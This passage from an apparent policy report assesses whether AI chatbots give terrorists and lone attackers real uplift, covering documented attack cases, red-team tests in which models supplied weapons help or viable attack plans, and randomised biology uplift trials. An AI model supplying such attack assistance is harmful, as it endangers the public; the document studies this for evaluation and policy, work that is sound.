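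*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 CSIS brief by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian, comes closer to what the fighters described. Byman and Subrahmanian portray terrorist groups as conservative organisations that adopt technology selectively, usually after it becomes commercially available, and they expect the effect of AI to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". They borrow a sentence on speculative scenarios from Glazzard and colleagues, so the two papers are not fully independent.

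The interviews fit Byman and Subrahmanian's main prediction well. The fighters used ordinary commercial products for familiar tasks and reported many small gains. Byman and Subrahmanian also argue in their brief that AI does not replace organisation, money or experience, and nothing in the interviews contradicts this. Their emphasis on propaganda and recruitment seems less well supported, since the fighters described using AI extensively in combat.

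The brief is also less convincing about who benefits. It predicts that AI will modestly raise the competence of "lower-level actors" by letting people with little training do work that once needed experts. Boko Haram did not let its least trained people use AI. The users were commanders, engineers and bomb-makers, who told Juelich that their main limitation was a shortage of people with technical expertise. They had found AI more useful to people who already had some knowledge.

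Evidence from one insurgency cannot show how terrorists in general use AI. According to the study, the Islamic State has probably trained other affiliates too, because it shares techniques across its branches, but the interviews provide no direct evidence of this. Bacon, who had recently returned from Somalia, thought that al-Shabaab, the al-Qaeda affiliate there, was somewhat behind Boko Haram. The Somali government had gained more from AI than al-Shabaab had, particularly through cameras that track vehicles in Mogadishu.

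### Why organised groups may gain more than novices

An organised group can use advice in ways that an isolated novice usually cannot. It can give a question to someone with enough background to judge the answer, test the answer somewhere safe, and teach the result to hundreds of fighters. It can also survive a mistake that would kill or expose a lone attacker.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of a chatbot's answers to some practical question work when tried. A novice who gets only one attempt has a 60% chance of having a working answer. A group that can test three different answers beforehand has a 94% chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.4³). If it then uses that answer in 50 attacks, all 50 benefit from the testing.

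Practice matters as well as testing. ISWAP's motorcyclists had to practice what the AI's answer described repeatedly before they could do it. Breivik had to rent a farm for space, but ISWAP controlled territory where its members could practice.

One reasonable objection is that novices have more to gain because they start with so little. An armed group already has veterans, manuals and foreign contacts, so a chatbot may add only a few per cent to its competence, while a novice with no other help might double or triple theirs. Even if so, AI could still matter to armed groups, because a small proportional gain adds up over hundreds of attacks. The interviews cannot show which effect is larger, since Juelich studied only members of an organisation and had no novices for comparison.

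Organisation also has disadvantages. A fighter who must send a question through his commander may wait a long time for the answer, and the question may be garbled on the way, whereas a lone user can describe the problem himself and ask again at once. A coercive group may also discourage members from admitting that something has failed, as Aum did. The accounts of reviews after attacks suggest, however, that at least some Boko Haram commanders wanted to hear what had gone wrong.

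Al-Shabaab shows that size and experience are not enough for a group to adopt AI. According to Bacon, it restricts phone and internet use because American air strikes make any signal dangerous. It is also trying to absorb drone skills that some of its members learned from the Houthis in Yemen, and few organisations can take on two new technologies at once. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, lists resources, group structure, pressure from counter-terrorism and opportunities to learn from others among the influences on how quickly extremists adopt AI. Boko Haram had the opportunity to learn from the Islamic State, which sent it teachers and equipment.

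Governments can target these conditions as well as the chatbots themselves. Stopping trainers, seizing laptops or making it dangerous to go online could reduce what a group gets from AI, even if the models remain available. These measures would do little against a novice alone at home with an ordinary account.

Testing also helps only when fighters can see whether something worked. They can quickly discard bad advice about jumping a trench or firing a captured gun because failure is obvious. Aum's biologists, by contrast, kept releasing material that did nothing. An armed group that turned from bombs to biological weapons would therefore lose much of the benefit of trial and error, unless it had someone who could recognise failure and was willing to report it.

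## Individual attackers who consulted chatbots

Unlike Boko Haram, someone planning an attack at home usually has no engineers or bomb-makers to judge a chatbot's answers and no territory in which to test them. *"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI*, from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), identified at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America that involved generative AI between the start of 2025 and October 2026. In most such cases, the public knows that the attacker used a chatbot but not whether it made any difference.

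### Las Vegas and Palm Springs

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, just before the vehicle exploded. Michigan Public's *Man who exploded Cybertruck in Las Vegas used ChatGPT in planning* (2025) reports that seven people had minor injuries and the hotel had virtually no damage. The sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called the use of AI a "game-changer" and said he knew of no earlier case on US soil in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a device.

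Livelsberger was a soldier in the US Army's special forces who had deployed twice to Afghanistan. He had experience with weapons, though that does not prove he could build a bomb. He asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and the law on fireworks. OpenAI said in a statement carried by Scripps News' *Investigators* that the model had given him information already public on the internet, along with warnings. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but a search engine also provides good information on the topics that police listed. Experts disagreed about how much ChatGPT's role mattered, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025).

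His notes described the explosion as a stunt meant to be a "wake up call", so the small amount of harm does not show that he was incompetent. The explosion is also not proof that the advice worked, because nearly a week later officials were still uncertain what had set it off.

The Palm Springs bombing is a better candidate for uplift. On 17 May 2025, Guy Bartkus, who believed that people should not be born without their consent, blew up a car outside a fertility clinic. He killed himself, injured other people and wrecked the building. *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025) reports that officials called it possibly the largest bomb scene ever in Southern California.

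The Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges* summarises the criminal complaint against Daniel Park, whom Bartkus had met through online forums. The complaint alleges, but does not establish, that Park shipped Bartkus large quantities of explosive precursors. Records from an AI chat application show Bartkus researching explosions three days before Park came to stay in January. Park stayed for two weeks, and the two men spent time "running experiments" in a garage. The attack came 14 weeks after Park left.

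Bartkus's large homemade bomb worked, and the department mentions no training that would explain it. But he also had a supplier, a partner in the experiments, a private place to work and several months. The chat records show what he looked up, but he may have learned more from the experiments than from the chatbot's answers. A search engine might have served him just as well, since bomb instructions circulated long before chatbots.

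In a third bombing case, a man arrested in June 2025 for throwing a homemade bomb onto subway tracks in New York said he had "used AI" to help make it (Wells, 2025, *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*). People under arrest sometimes have reason to share the blame, and his remark does not show what the AI contributed.

### Attacks with knives and guns

Several of the other known cases involved weapons that need little technical skill. In May 2025 a 16-year-old stabbed three girls at his school in Pirkkala, Finland. According to ASIS International, he had spent months using a chatbot to refine a manifesto and a plan. He needed no technical instruction to use a knife, so any effect the chatbot had was probably on his intent and planning. It may have helped him organise his thoughts, and months of conversation, which a search engine would not have provided, may have kept him committed.

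The same is true of the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The family of a badly wounded child is suing OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT gave the 18-year-old attacker "information, guidance, and assistance" and that the company had specific knowledge of the attacker's planning. DIGIT reports that an OpenAI employee had flagged the attacker's use of ChatGPT as consistent with planning violence. If so, the conversations gave the company a chance to alert the police before the attack. In the coached plots, by contrast, informants among the contacts often did alert the police.

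Florida's attorney general has expanded an investigation of OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University, according to an article published by the House Homeland Security Committee. The suspect allegedly discussed plans for a campus attack with ChatGPT. In August 2026, Canadian police arrested a Montreal teenager suspected of planning a school attack and alleged that he had used AI to do so. They arrested him before any attack, so his case provides almost no evidence about competence.

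Some cases have even less to do with skill. Prosecutors told the court that a Massachusetts teenager charged with murdering his mother and brother had used ChatGPT for stories about killing his family (Tsui and Riess, 2026, *Teen charged with murder of mother and brother used ChatGPT*). He has pleaded not guilty. Such conversations may be good evidence of what someone was thinking, but the stories don't provide technical help.

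Chatbots seem to have given these young people attention and encouragement, roughly what the Islamic State's coaches gave most of their American recruits. In DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that counters online threats, says she sees no evidence that AI is creating more terrorists. But she says it can speed someone's progress towards violence by validating grievances before any research or planning begins.

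### More than 30 cases and 70 deaths

The largest public collection is Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker, which lists over 30 publicly reported cases in which someone used AI as an "operational assistant". The tracker covers terrorism, extremism and other mass violence. The group's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) links these cases to at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths.

Counts of deaths linked to AI-assisted attacks can include deaths that AI did not cause. If a gunman asks a chatbot about his target and then kills five people, all five can be counted, even if he would have killed them anyway. Groups also caused some of the deaths. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports Tech Against Terrorism's finding that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November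 2025.

Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, describe a notable rise in attackers who used AI to plan, research and prepare. But more people now use chatbots for everything else too. Wells predicted that AI would appear in more investigations for this reason alone, and warned that it would be hard to tell innovation by terrorists from ordinary habit.

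A rough calculation shows how large that effect could be. Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026) reports 45 terrorist attacks in the European Union in 2025, and that most attacks and plots involved lone actors or small groups. If one attacker in four had used a chatbot for something connected with the attack, simply because people now look things up that way, the EU alone would have produced about 11 cases in one year, even if the chatbots had helped nobody. ICCT found the same number across two continents in almost two years, so either attackers use chatbots less than other people do, or many cases never become public.

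### How testers judge whether an answer helps

Real cases reveal little about what the chatbots contributed, so several organisations have tested the models directly. Tech Against Terrorism put almost 2,500 requests based on real terrorist uses to 27 models and published the results in July 2026. About a third of the responses gave usable help beyond what a web search would provide. Some accounts, including ICCT's, incorrectly describe this figure as a third of the models.

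In *Guardrails Under Test*, Hadley (2026) explains how the organisation he directs made the comparison. For each request, an automated system ran equivalent web searches and gathered what a competent person could find in a comparable time. Graders then assessed how much the model's response added. On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, they also had to check accuracy, since a confident but wrong answer is no help. Fifteen models gave at least one answer about such weapons or explosives that went beyond public sources, and nine gave some that were accurate and detailed enough to act on.

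This is a much better standard than asking whether a model refused, but its time limit can overstate uplift. A plotter with months to spare can search for much longer than the comparison allows, so an answer that counts as uplift may only save him a few evenings of searching. A poor researcher might gain more than the test suggests, because he would find less on his own than the competent person in the comparison.

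The sample also differs from what most attackers use. Only four of the 27 models were closed, meaning available only through their developers, while ChatGPT, which is closed, dominates the known individual cases. Two of the other models had lost all their safeguards and complied with 89% and 100% of requests. These two do not explain the result, because if every model received the same number of requests, leaving them out would lower the overall share of useful responses from 33% to no less than about 28%.

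Hadley calls the figures a lower bound because the testers asked each question once, in English, with no follow-up. The pilot also covered only 26 of about 150 types of misuse. Real users can keep asking, but they must recognise wrong answers without graders to help them.

Other tests have produced very different figures, largely because they count different things. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN in which researchers posed as teenagers. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* describes Tech Against Terrorism's follow-up in October 2026, which covered more than 130 models. Congress's auditors covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026.

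| Test | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tech Against Terrorism, July 2026 | Usable help beyond a web search | About a third of responses |
| Tech Against Terrorism, October 2026 | One complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject, or a score below 90 out of 100 | Three in five models failed |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN, late 2025 | "Actionable assistance" | About 75% of responses |
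| GAO, spring 2026 | A viable attack plan | All four platforms, each in under 12 hours |

The October standard is deliberately severe. A model that refuses 99.5% of requests on mass-casualty subjects would have a 78% chance of giving at least one bad answer in 300 attempts (1 − 0.995³⁰⁰). The standard is sensible for developers because a determined user can ask 300 times, but it does not measure how much help a typical plotter gets.

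GAO's investigators came closest to getting a whole plan. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that two platforms produced plans for mass-casualty bombings and the other two produced plans for attacks on the electrical grid. The trained investigators judged the plans "viable" on paper, without having to buy anything, build anything or hide from anyone. Their result shows that a competent person can get a plan from a chatbot, but not whether an incompetent person could carry it out.

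Useful chatbot answers can lead to few additional attacks, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 plotters ask a chatbot about bombs and 33 get useful help, which raises their chance of competent execution from 0.1 to 0.3. If half can get the materials and 40% of those go undetected, about two of the 33 succeed (33 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4). Without help, about 0.7 would have succeeded. The help triples their success rate but adds only about 1.3 successful attacks per 100 plotters. The most important assumption here is that advice can triple competence, and testing a model's answers can't establish whether it does.

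### Whether guns and bombs are the likeliest route

AI companies have put much of their effort into preventing their models from helping with weapons of mass destruction. Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues in Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* that they are neglecting a more likely danger. Terrorists kill thousands of people every year with guns and explosives, and technical incompetence and poor logistics are major causes of failure. Better information could therefore make many of these attacks deadlier.

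Brobst supports this with two comparisons. The Boston Marathon bombers killed five people, by his count, and the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168. The San Bernardino attackers killed 14, and the Islamic State's team in Paris killed 130. He attributes the differences largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI can assist with.

The comparisons mix competence with other advantages. The Paris attack involved nine men backed by the Islamic State, while the San Bernardino attack involved two people. A chatbot could have improved the smaller team's plan but could not have supplied more attackers. Oklahoma City is a better example of the effect of competence, because lone attackers and pairs have often failed with bombs. But Brobst himself attributes the bombers' knowledge to both military training and publications that other people could read. If a lack of written information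 had been the main obstacle, there would probably have been many more bombings on that scale.

His main claim holds despite these objections because it is about frequency. Far more people want to attack with guns and bombs than with disease, and more of them can get what they need. But most deaths from terrorism occur in insurgencies, so the argument applies better to groups like Boko Haram than to individuals. Among individuals, technical advice matters mostly to would-be bombers, and the safeguards seem strongest for explosives. In Tech Against Terrorism's July test, the models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about knives or acquiring firearms. The lower refusal rate matters less for knives than for guns, at least where the law makes guns scarce.

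A rare kind of attack can add more to expected deaths than a common one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that conventional terrorism kills 5,000 people a year and AI makes it 5% deadlier. That adds 250 deaths a year. If AI also adds a one in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills ten million people, that adds 1,000 expected deaths a year. Companies could reasonably spend more on preventing the rarer attack and still spend too little on preventing the common one.

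Wells had been more sceptical a year earlier, writing in September 2025 that none of the public cases appeared to show AI providing a capability that would have been hard to get by other means. He based this on the Las Vegas, Pirkkala and New York subway cases, and was unsure whether at least two of the three were terrorism. His article did not discuss Palm Springs, which would have been a harder test, but the published details of that case do not contradict his conclusion, and neither do those of the 2026 school attacks. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, likewise told DW that he expected many more attacks to involve AI but doubted that AI would make them more successful.

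Hadley thinks this objection wrongly focuses on a single disclosure that would enable someone to build a device they otherwise couldn't. A long conversation may instead correct one mistake, settle one doubt and make the project feel serious. "A determined person will eventually find most information," he told DW, but people who lacked time or ability can now get much further, much faster. That is plausible, especially for beginners who would otherwise have given up. The claim is also difficult to test with published cases, because many small improvements leave no single piece of advice for investigators to identify.

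### Which cases become public

Chat logs usually surface after an arrest or a death, when police search a phone or ask a company for its records, so the known cases are not a representative sample. People who gave up after a model refused their requests leave almost no public trace, although they would be the best evidence that safeguards work. The known cases also leave out people who got bad advice, failed at home and lost interest, and people who deleted their chatbot conversations or ran a model on their own computer.

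Few successful attacks by lone killers probably stay hidden, because mass killings attract intense investigation and the attacker is usually dead or in custody by the end of the day. AI's role in an attack can stay hidden, however. DW notes that security agencies often withhold such details, and a prosecutor who has a confession and a weapon has little need to establish what a suspect learned from a chatbot. People can also suspect that AI played a role before there is evidence that it did. When police evacuated 80 properties after raiding the apartment of a "doomsday prepper", the headline of Talker News' *Is ChatGPT to blame for doomsday dude building a bomb?* (2026) raised ChatGPT's involvement only as a question.

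Nobody keeps a comparable list of attackers who used a search engine, because such use is no longer newsworthy. Without one, 30 cases involving chatbots cannot show that chatbot users succeed more often than other plotters. It would be more useful to compare similar people with and without AI help, including those who failed or gave up.

Prosecutions also lag behind the technology because, as Hadley points out, they reflect conduct from months or years earlier. Livelsberger consulted ChatGPT at the end of 2024, and Bartkus was asking about explosives in January 2025. Wells's finding therefore applies to models much weaker than those available in December 2026. It is reasonable evidence that early chatbots made few incapable attackers capable, but weak evidence about what current ones could do.

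## Trials that gave novices AI help with biology

Criminal cases rarely show what an attacker would have managed without a chatbot, but an experiment can. In a randomised uplift trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without AI, then give everyone the same tasks. The two groups start roughly alike, so a large difference in their results is probably due to the AI. The volunteers also have a working laboratory, lawful materials and permission to use both, so they are limited mainly by competence, not by suppliers refusing orders or police intervening.

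### The laboratory trial of 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, so they had some familiarity with science even though they were new to laboratory work.

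One group of 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. The researchers set five tasks that together model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, had to pick their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could not ask anyone for help. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

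The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no AI (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant, and two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times it, so if the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the rate with AI could be anything from 1.6% to 17%.

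The interval is wide because almost everyone failed. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, while a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters expected 12% and 27%. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result makes success rates as high as the panel expected very unlikely, but it does not rule out the panel's expectation that AI would a little more than double the success rate.

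There were some signs that AI helped. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the internet group. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 62.5%. That difference is statistically significant, but it is one of many comparisons and comes from a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. Hong and colleagues also pooled the results across tasks after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

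People with AI also got further before failing, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a group that is ahead at one step will usually be ahead at the next. Active Site, which ran the trial, calls the overall pattern a positive trend in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* The lead would matter if more time would let people with AI finish the work, but much less if the same final obstacle would stop both groups.

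Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Those with AI considered it less helpful by the end than in the second week, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Heavy users of the models did no better at growing cells than light users.

In a post for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, writes that the result surprised most specialists and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk also moved closer together after they saw the result and each other's forecasts.

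### The gap between the screen and the bench

The same generation of models helped novices far more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding problems from about 5% to over 17%. The study describes this as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio, and accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5. The one exception was a long written exercise in virology, where novices with and without AI scored about the same.

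Both results can be right, because answering questions tests only knowledge, while bench work also takes practical skill. Earlier laboratory studies were too small to establish how much AI helps with bench work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, for example, had ten participants, and Gupta and colleagues describe its result as a trend in favour of AI, with too few participants to be conclusive.

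### Whether tacit knowledge is still a barrier

One side of the dispute holds that written advice, however good, cannot replace practice. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a protocol records only what its writer can put into words. Her main example is a Soviet anthrax weapon designed at one institute for production at a plant in Kazakhstan. The plant had detailed protocols, samples and trained staff, yet it took five years to succeed. The designers had to work on site with the staff, and the process had to change to suit the new plant.

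She also argues that tacit knowledge includes more than the tricks that experts forget to write down. Some of it belongs to a team and is lost when the team breaks up, and some lies in how an organisation divides and checks its work. An adviser who instructs one person cannot supply either. Her last objection is that a dangerous organism still has to be turned into a weapon, and assessments that stop at the first stage miss the difficulty of making all the stages of a weapons programme fit together.

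Kathleen Vogel, who studies biological threats at Arizona State University, similarly accepts that AI could become a concern for bioweapons but considers that possibility distant. She also notes that tacit skills mattered in past programmes. She makes these points briefly in an article about using AI to assess threats, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues them more fully.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), by contrast, argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that belief in tacit knowledge as a barrier has created a false sense of security. They cite Anders Breivik, who taught himself difficult chemistry, and use his case to list elements of technical success that a model can put into words. They then asked three models from 2024 about recreating a virus and judged the guidance accurate. They concluded that such models could already guide a motivated person in developing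 a biological weapon.

Their evidence shows that the models gave good instructions, but nobody tried to follow them. Breivik's success is also only one case, and it was in chemistry. Danzig said of Aum that chemists can follow a recipe, while biologists need a feel for the work.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), who work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. They put learning to follow a long procedure reliably, or to recognise common failures, at weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure at years. They accept that expert judgment is a real barrier, but think the simplest routes to misuse do not require it.

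Hong and colleagues' trial supports Jia and colleagues on basic skills. Most participants without AI learned to grow cells within eight weeks and without a teacher, although specialists had expected this to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. But only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, even with a well-equipped laboratory and simplified versions of the work, so the whole sequence was much harder than growing cells, its easiest part. The trial also contradicts Brent and McKelvey's inference that accurate guidance makes a user capable, at least for novices. Participants given AI used stronger models than the three Brent and McKelvey tested, but they were not clearly more likely to finish than those without it.

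It is less certain whether tacit knowledge explains that failure. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on one core task, which began with choices that participants could make entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded. The reanalysis found that, in their final attempt, only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, which puts the success rate at 12 of 29 (41%).

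Wrong advice from the models therefore caused some of the failures that had looked like clumsiness. If all 60 people who requested materials had made workable choices and succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who did, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who recognised good advice were presumably more able in other ways. And 17 of the 29 still failed, so a lack of practical skill could also explain many of the failures.

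Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make the consequential mistakes they found, and handle badly worded questions better. The notebook evidence makes the trial a poor guide to what a novice could do with current models. Mak is an author of both SecureBio pieces, so they are not independent, but the notebook evidence does not depend on her view of tacit knowledge.

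These results do not test Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's larger claims. Participants in the trial worked alone on separate tasks, and none was asked to combine the stages, scale up the work or turn a product into a weapon. If those steps are the main difficulty, even a trial in which AI helped every participant finish would be weak evidence of who could carry out an attack.

### Trials with stronger models

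No laboratory trial of comparable size with 2026 models seems to have appeared, partly because such trials take a long time. Righetti reports that the 2025 trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and that four new leading models came out while it was running. He proposes a new trial every six months to check the quicker tests that companies run before each release.

The later human studies have tested planning instead. In the largest, Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and Nemesys Insights, a consultancy, had 527 non-experts write attack plans, 139 of them for a biological scenario. The study counted AI's help as material uplift only if it raised a score by a statistically significant amount of at least a tenth of the scale, both for people who started from scratch and for people who revised an earlier plan. The biological plans did not meet this standard. Only the radiological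 plans did, and Amazon reports that the model fell below the threshold after the company added safeguards.

AI could have had some effect on the biological plans and still failed such a strict test. Even so, the graders thought the average AI-assisted biological plan was unlikely to release the agent as intended. Scientists gave it a 7% chance, while specialists in terrorism and security gave it 25%. The scientists may have seen obstacles that the others could not. The graders judged only written plans, and nobody carried out any part of one.

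Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a small planning trial with a newer model. Novices used either Beam or Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, to plan the reconstruction of a virus. The result was not statistically significant. Nobody worked without AI, so the trial could only show whether Beam helps more than another AI model does. Reflection says laboratory trials of more capable models are at an early stage.

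Other new work concerns skills that the 2025 trial found hard to convey in text. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, also from November, tests how well models interpret raw results from 100 routine laboratory tasks. These results often include ambiguous images and failed experiments. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but models still fall short on some of the tasks. A model that can see what is wrong with a spoiled sample would do part of a mentor's job, though someone would still have to prepare the next sample properly.

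*Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a plain-language request into an experiment and run the equipment. Turner thinks such laboratories can reduce the practical skill their users need. But people built the Shanghai laboratory, prepared its materials and repaired its faults, and the study did not test whether a novice could use it for anything dangerous.

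### Whom company thresholds assume AI would empower

AI companies publish frameworks that set the capability levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards. For biological and chemical weapons, the first level usually concerns help for people with little or basic training. Gupta and colleagues found that companies describe these people differently. Amazon refers to a "non-subject matter expert", OpenAI to "novice actors", and Anthropic to people with an undergraduate scientific background, while Google DeepMind describes actors by their resources. Some companies also have a higher level, which concerns help for experts with new kinds of weapon.

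A biology graduate with no laboratory job fits Anthropic's description of a non-expert, but Amazon's trial excluded anyone with a completed degree in the field. Two companies could therefore both report that their models do not help non-experts and be referring to different groups of people.

Gupta and colleagues propose that other trials also exclude experts and people with no technical education. They assume that people without such education cannot act on a model's instructions, which is plausible, but a trial could test it. Almost a fifth of the participants in the 2025 laboratory trial came from the humanities or other non-scientific subjects. Hong and colleagues found no sign that AI's effect on the task of growing cells depended on participants' earlier experience of biology, although they had too few participants to detect a moderate difference. People without technical education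 are also by far the largest group, and models are getting better at explaining things to beginners.

The reasons for excluding experts are weaker. Gupta and colleagues argue that an expert's existing ability would inflate the measured effect of AI. In a randomised trial it should not, because experts would be in both groups and their skill would raise both scores. If they scored close to the maximum without AI, it could help them less, which would shrink the measured effect. Leaving experts out still makes sense in a trial about novices, but experts then need a separate trial. Righetti urges researchers to begin pilot studies with experts now, and warns that recruiting teams of them and defining success will be harder.

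The upper limit on participants' qualifications also excludes many of the people who have tried to make biological weapons. Seiichi Endo of Aum had studied virology at doctoral level, and Rauf Ahmed, al-Qaeda's first specialist, was a microbiologist. Both would have been too qualified to take part, yet neither produced a working weapon. If people with some scientific training gain more from AI than beginners do, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests, trials that exclude anyone with a completed degree may leave out the people AI helps most.

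Anthropic places its newest models between the two thresholds. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treats the model as having reached the lower threshold, for known weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Treating a model as dangerous in the hands of novices is a decision about safeguards, which a company can make without a trial in which novices succeeded.

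Outsiders have trouble checking these decisions. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. They also found that several companies judge their models against those of competitors, which could lower standards everywhere over time. Reflection made this kind of comparison between Beam and Kimi K3. A model that helps novices no more than its rival does adds little danger by itself, but the comparison will not show whether the rival is already dangerous.

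### What the laboratory conditions leave out

The participants in the 2025 trial had no wish to harm anyone, so it provides no evidence about how AI affects intent. They also differed from most known attackers. They were mainly students in the Boston area who attended an average of 37 of 39 sessions, whereas *The Base Rate Study* found that lone-actor terrorists were less likely than other people to have been to university and more likely to have little self-control. A typical lone attacker would probably do worse than these participants, with or without AI.

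Hong and colleagues deliberately left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. An attacker has to take those steps first, and they may end the project. Leaving them out makes the tasks easier than a real plot, but the effect on the measured uplift is less clear. AI might help more with planning and purchasing than it did with laboratory work, or it might give advice that alerts a supplier.

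Participants also did not have to hide their work. They could leave it out overnight, and for one task an outside service could check their product and return the result within a day. Aum's biologists had no such service and kept releasing material that did nothing. A plotter who cannot safely have a sample tested may not learn that a chatbot's advice was wrong until the attack fails.

The study gave participants 156 hours of work, in 39 four-hour sessions, and the researchers forbade them to study the subject at home. Someone with a strong motive could spend far longer, as Breivik did, and might learn to get much better answers from a model. Righetti gives this slow learning as one reason trials may understate what AI can do in the real world. But the participants received hourly pay and a bonus for finishing the study, incentives that an attacker lacks, and 25 of them still gave up or missed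 too many sessions.

In the trial, people with AI reported about as much effort and frustration as people without it, and their confidence in its help declined over the weeks. This is a little evidence against the idea that AI helps people persist by making a hard project feel manageable, as Hadley suggests it does for would-be attackers. That confidence might last longer with models that make fewer mistakes.

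## A numerical model of which people AI would add

A trial can measure how many more novices complete a laboratory task with AI help, but not how many more epidemics would result. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) built a model for the research institute GovAI that tries to estimate the second number from the first. The model covers epidemics that one person or a very small cell causes deliberately with an engineered virus. It divides potential attackers by education, so it can be used to calculate which people AI would add.

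### Six factors and three groups

The model multiplies six factors:

- Number of people: those with a given level of education and enough money to try.
- Laboratory success: the share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory, with no police to worry about.
- Operational success: the share of those who could also manage it in the real world, where they must get materials, avoid arrest and release the virus.
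- Radicalisation: the share who would spend at least a month trying in a given year.
- Escalation: the chance that a release kills at least 10,000 people, which Righetti puts at 20%.
- Deaths: the number an epidemic of that kind would kill, 2.5 million on average.

In the model, laboratory success roughly corresponds to competence, and radicalisation corresponds to intent. Operational success combines access, detection and the remaining parts of competence, so the model cannot show which of these stops people outside the laboratory.

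Worldwide, the three groups are about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology (the specialists), 20 million with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (the graduates), and 200 million others.

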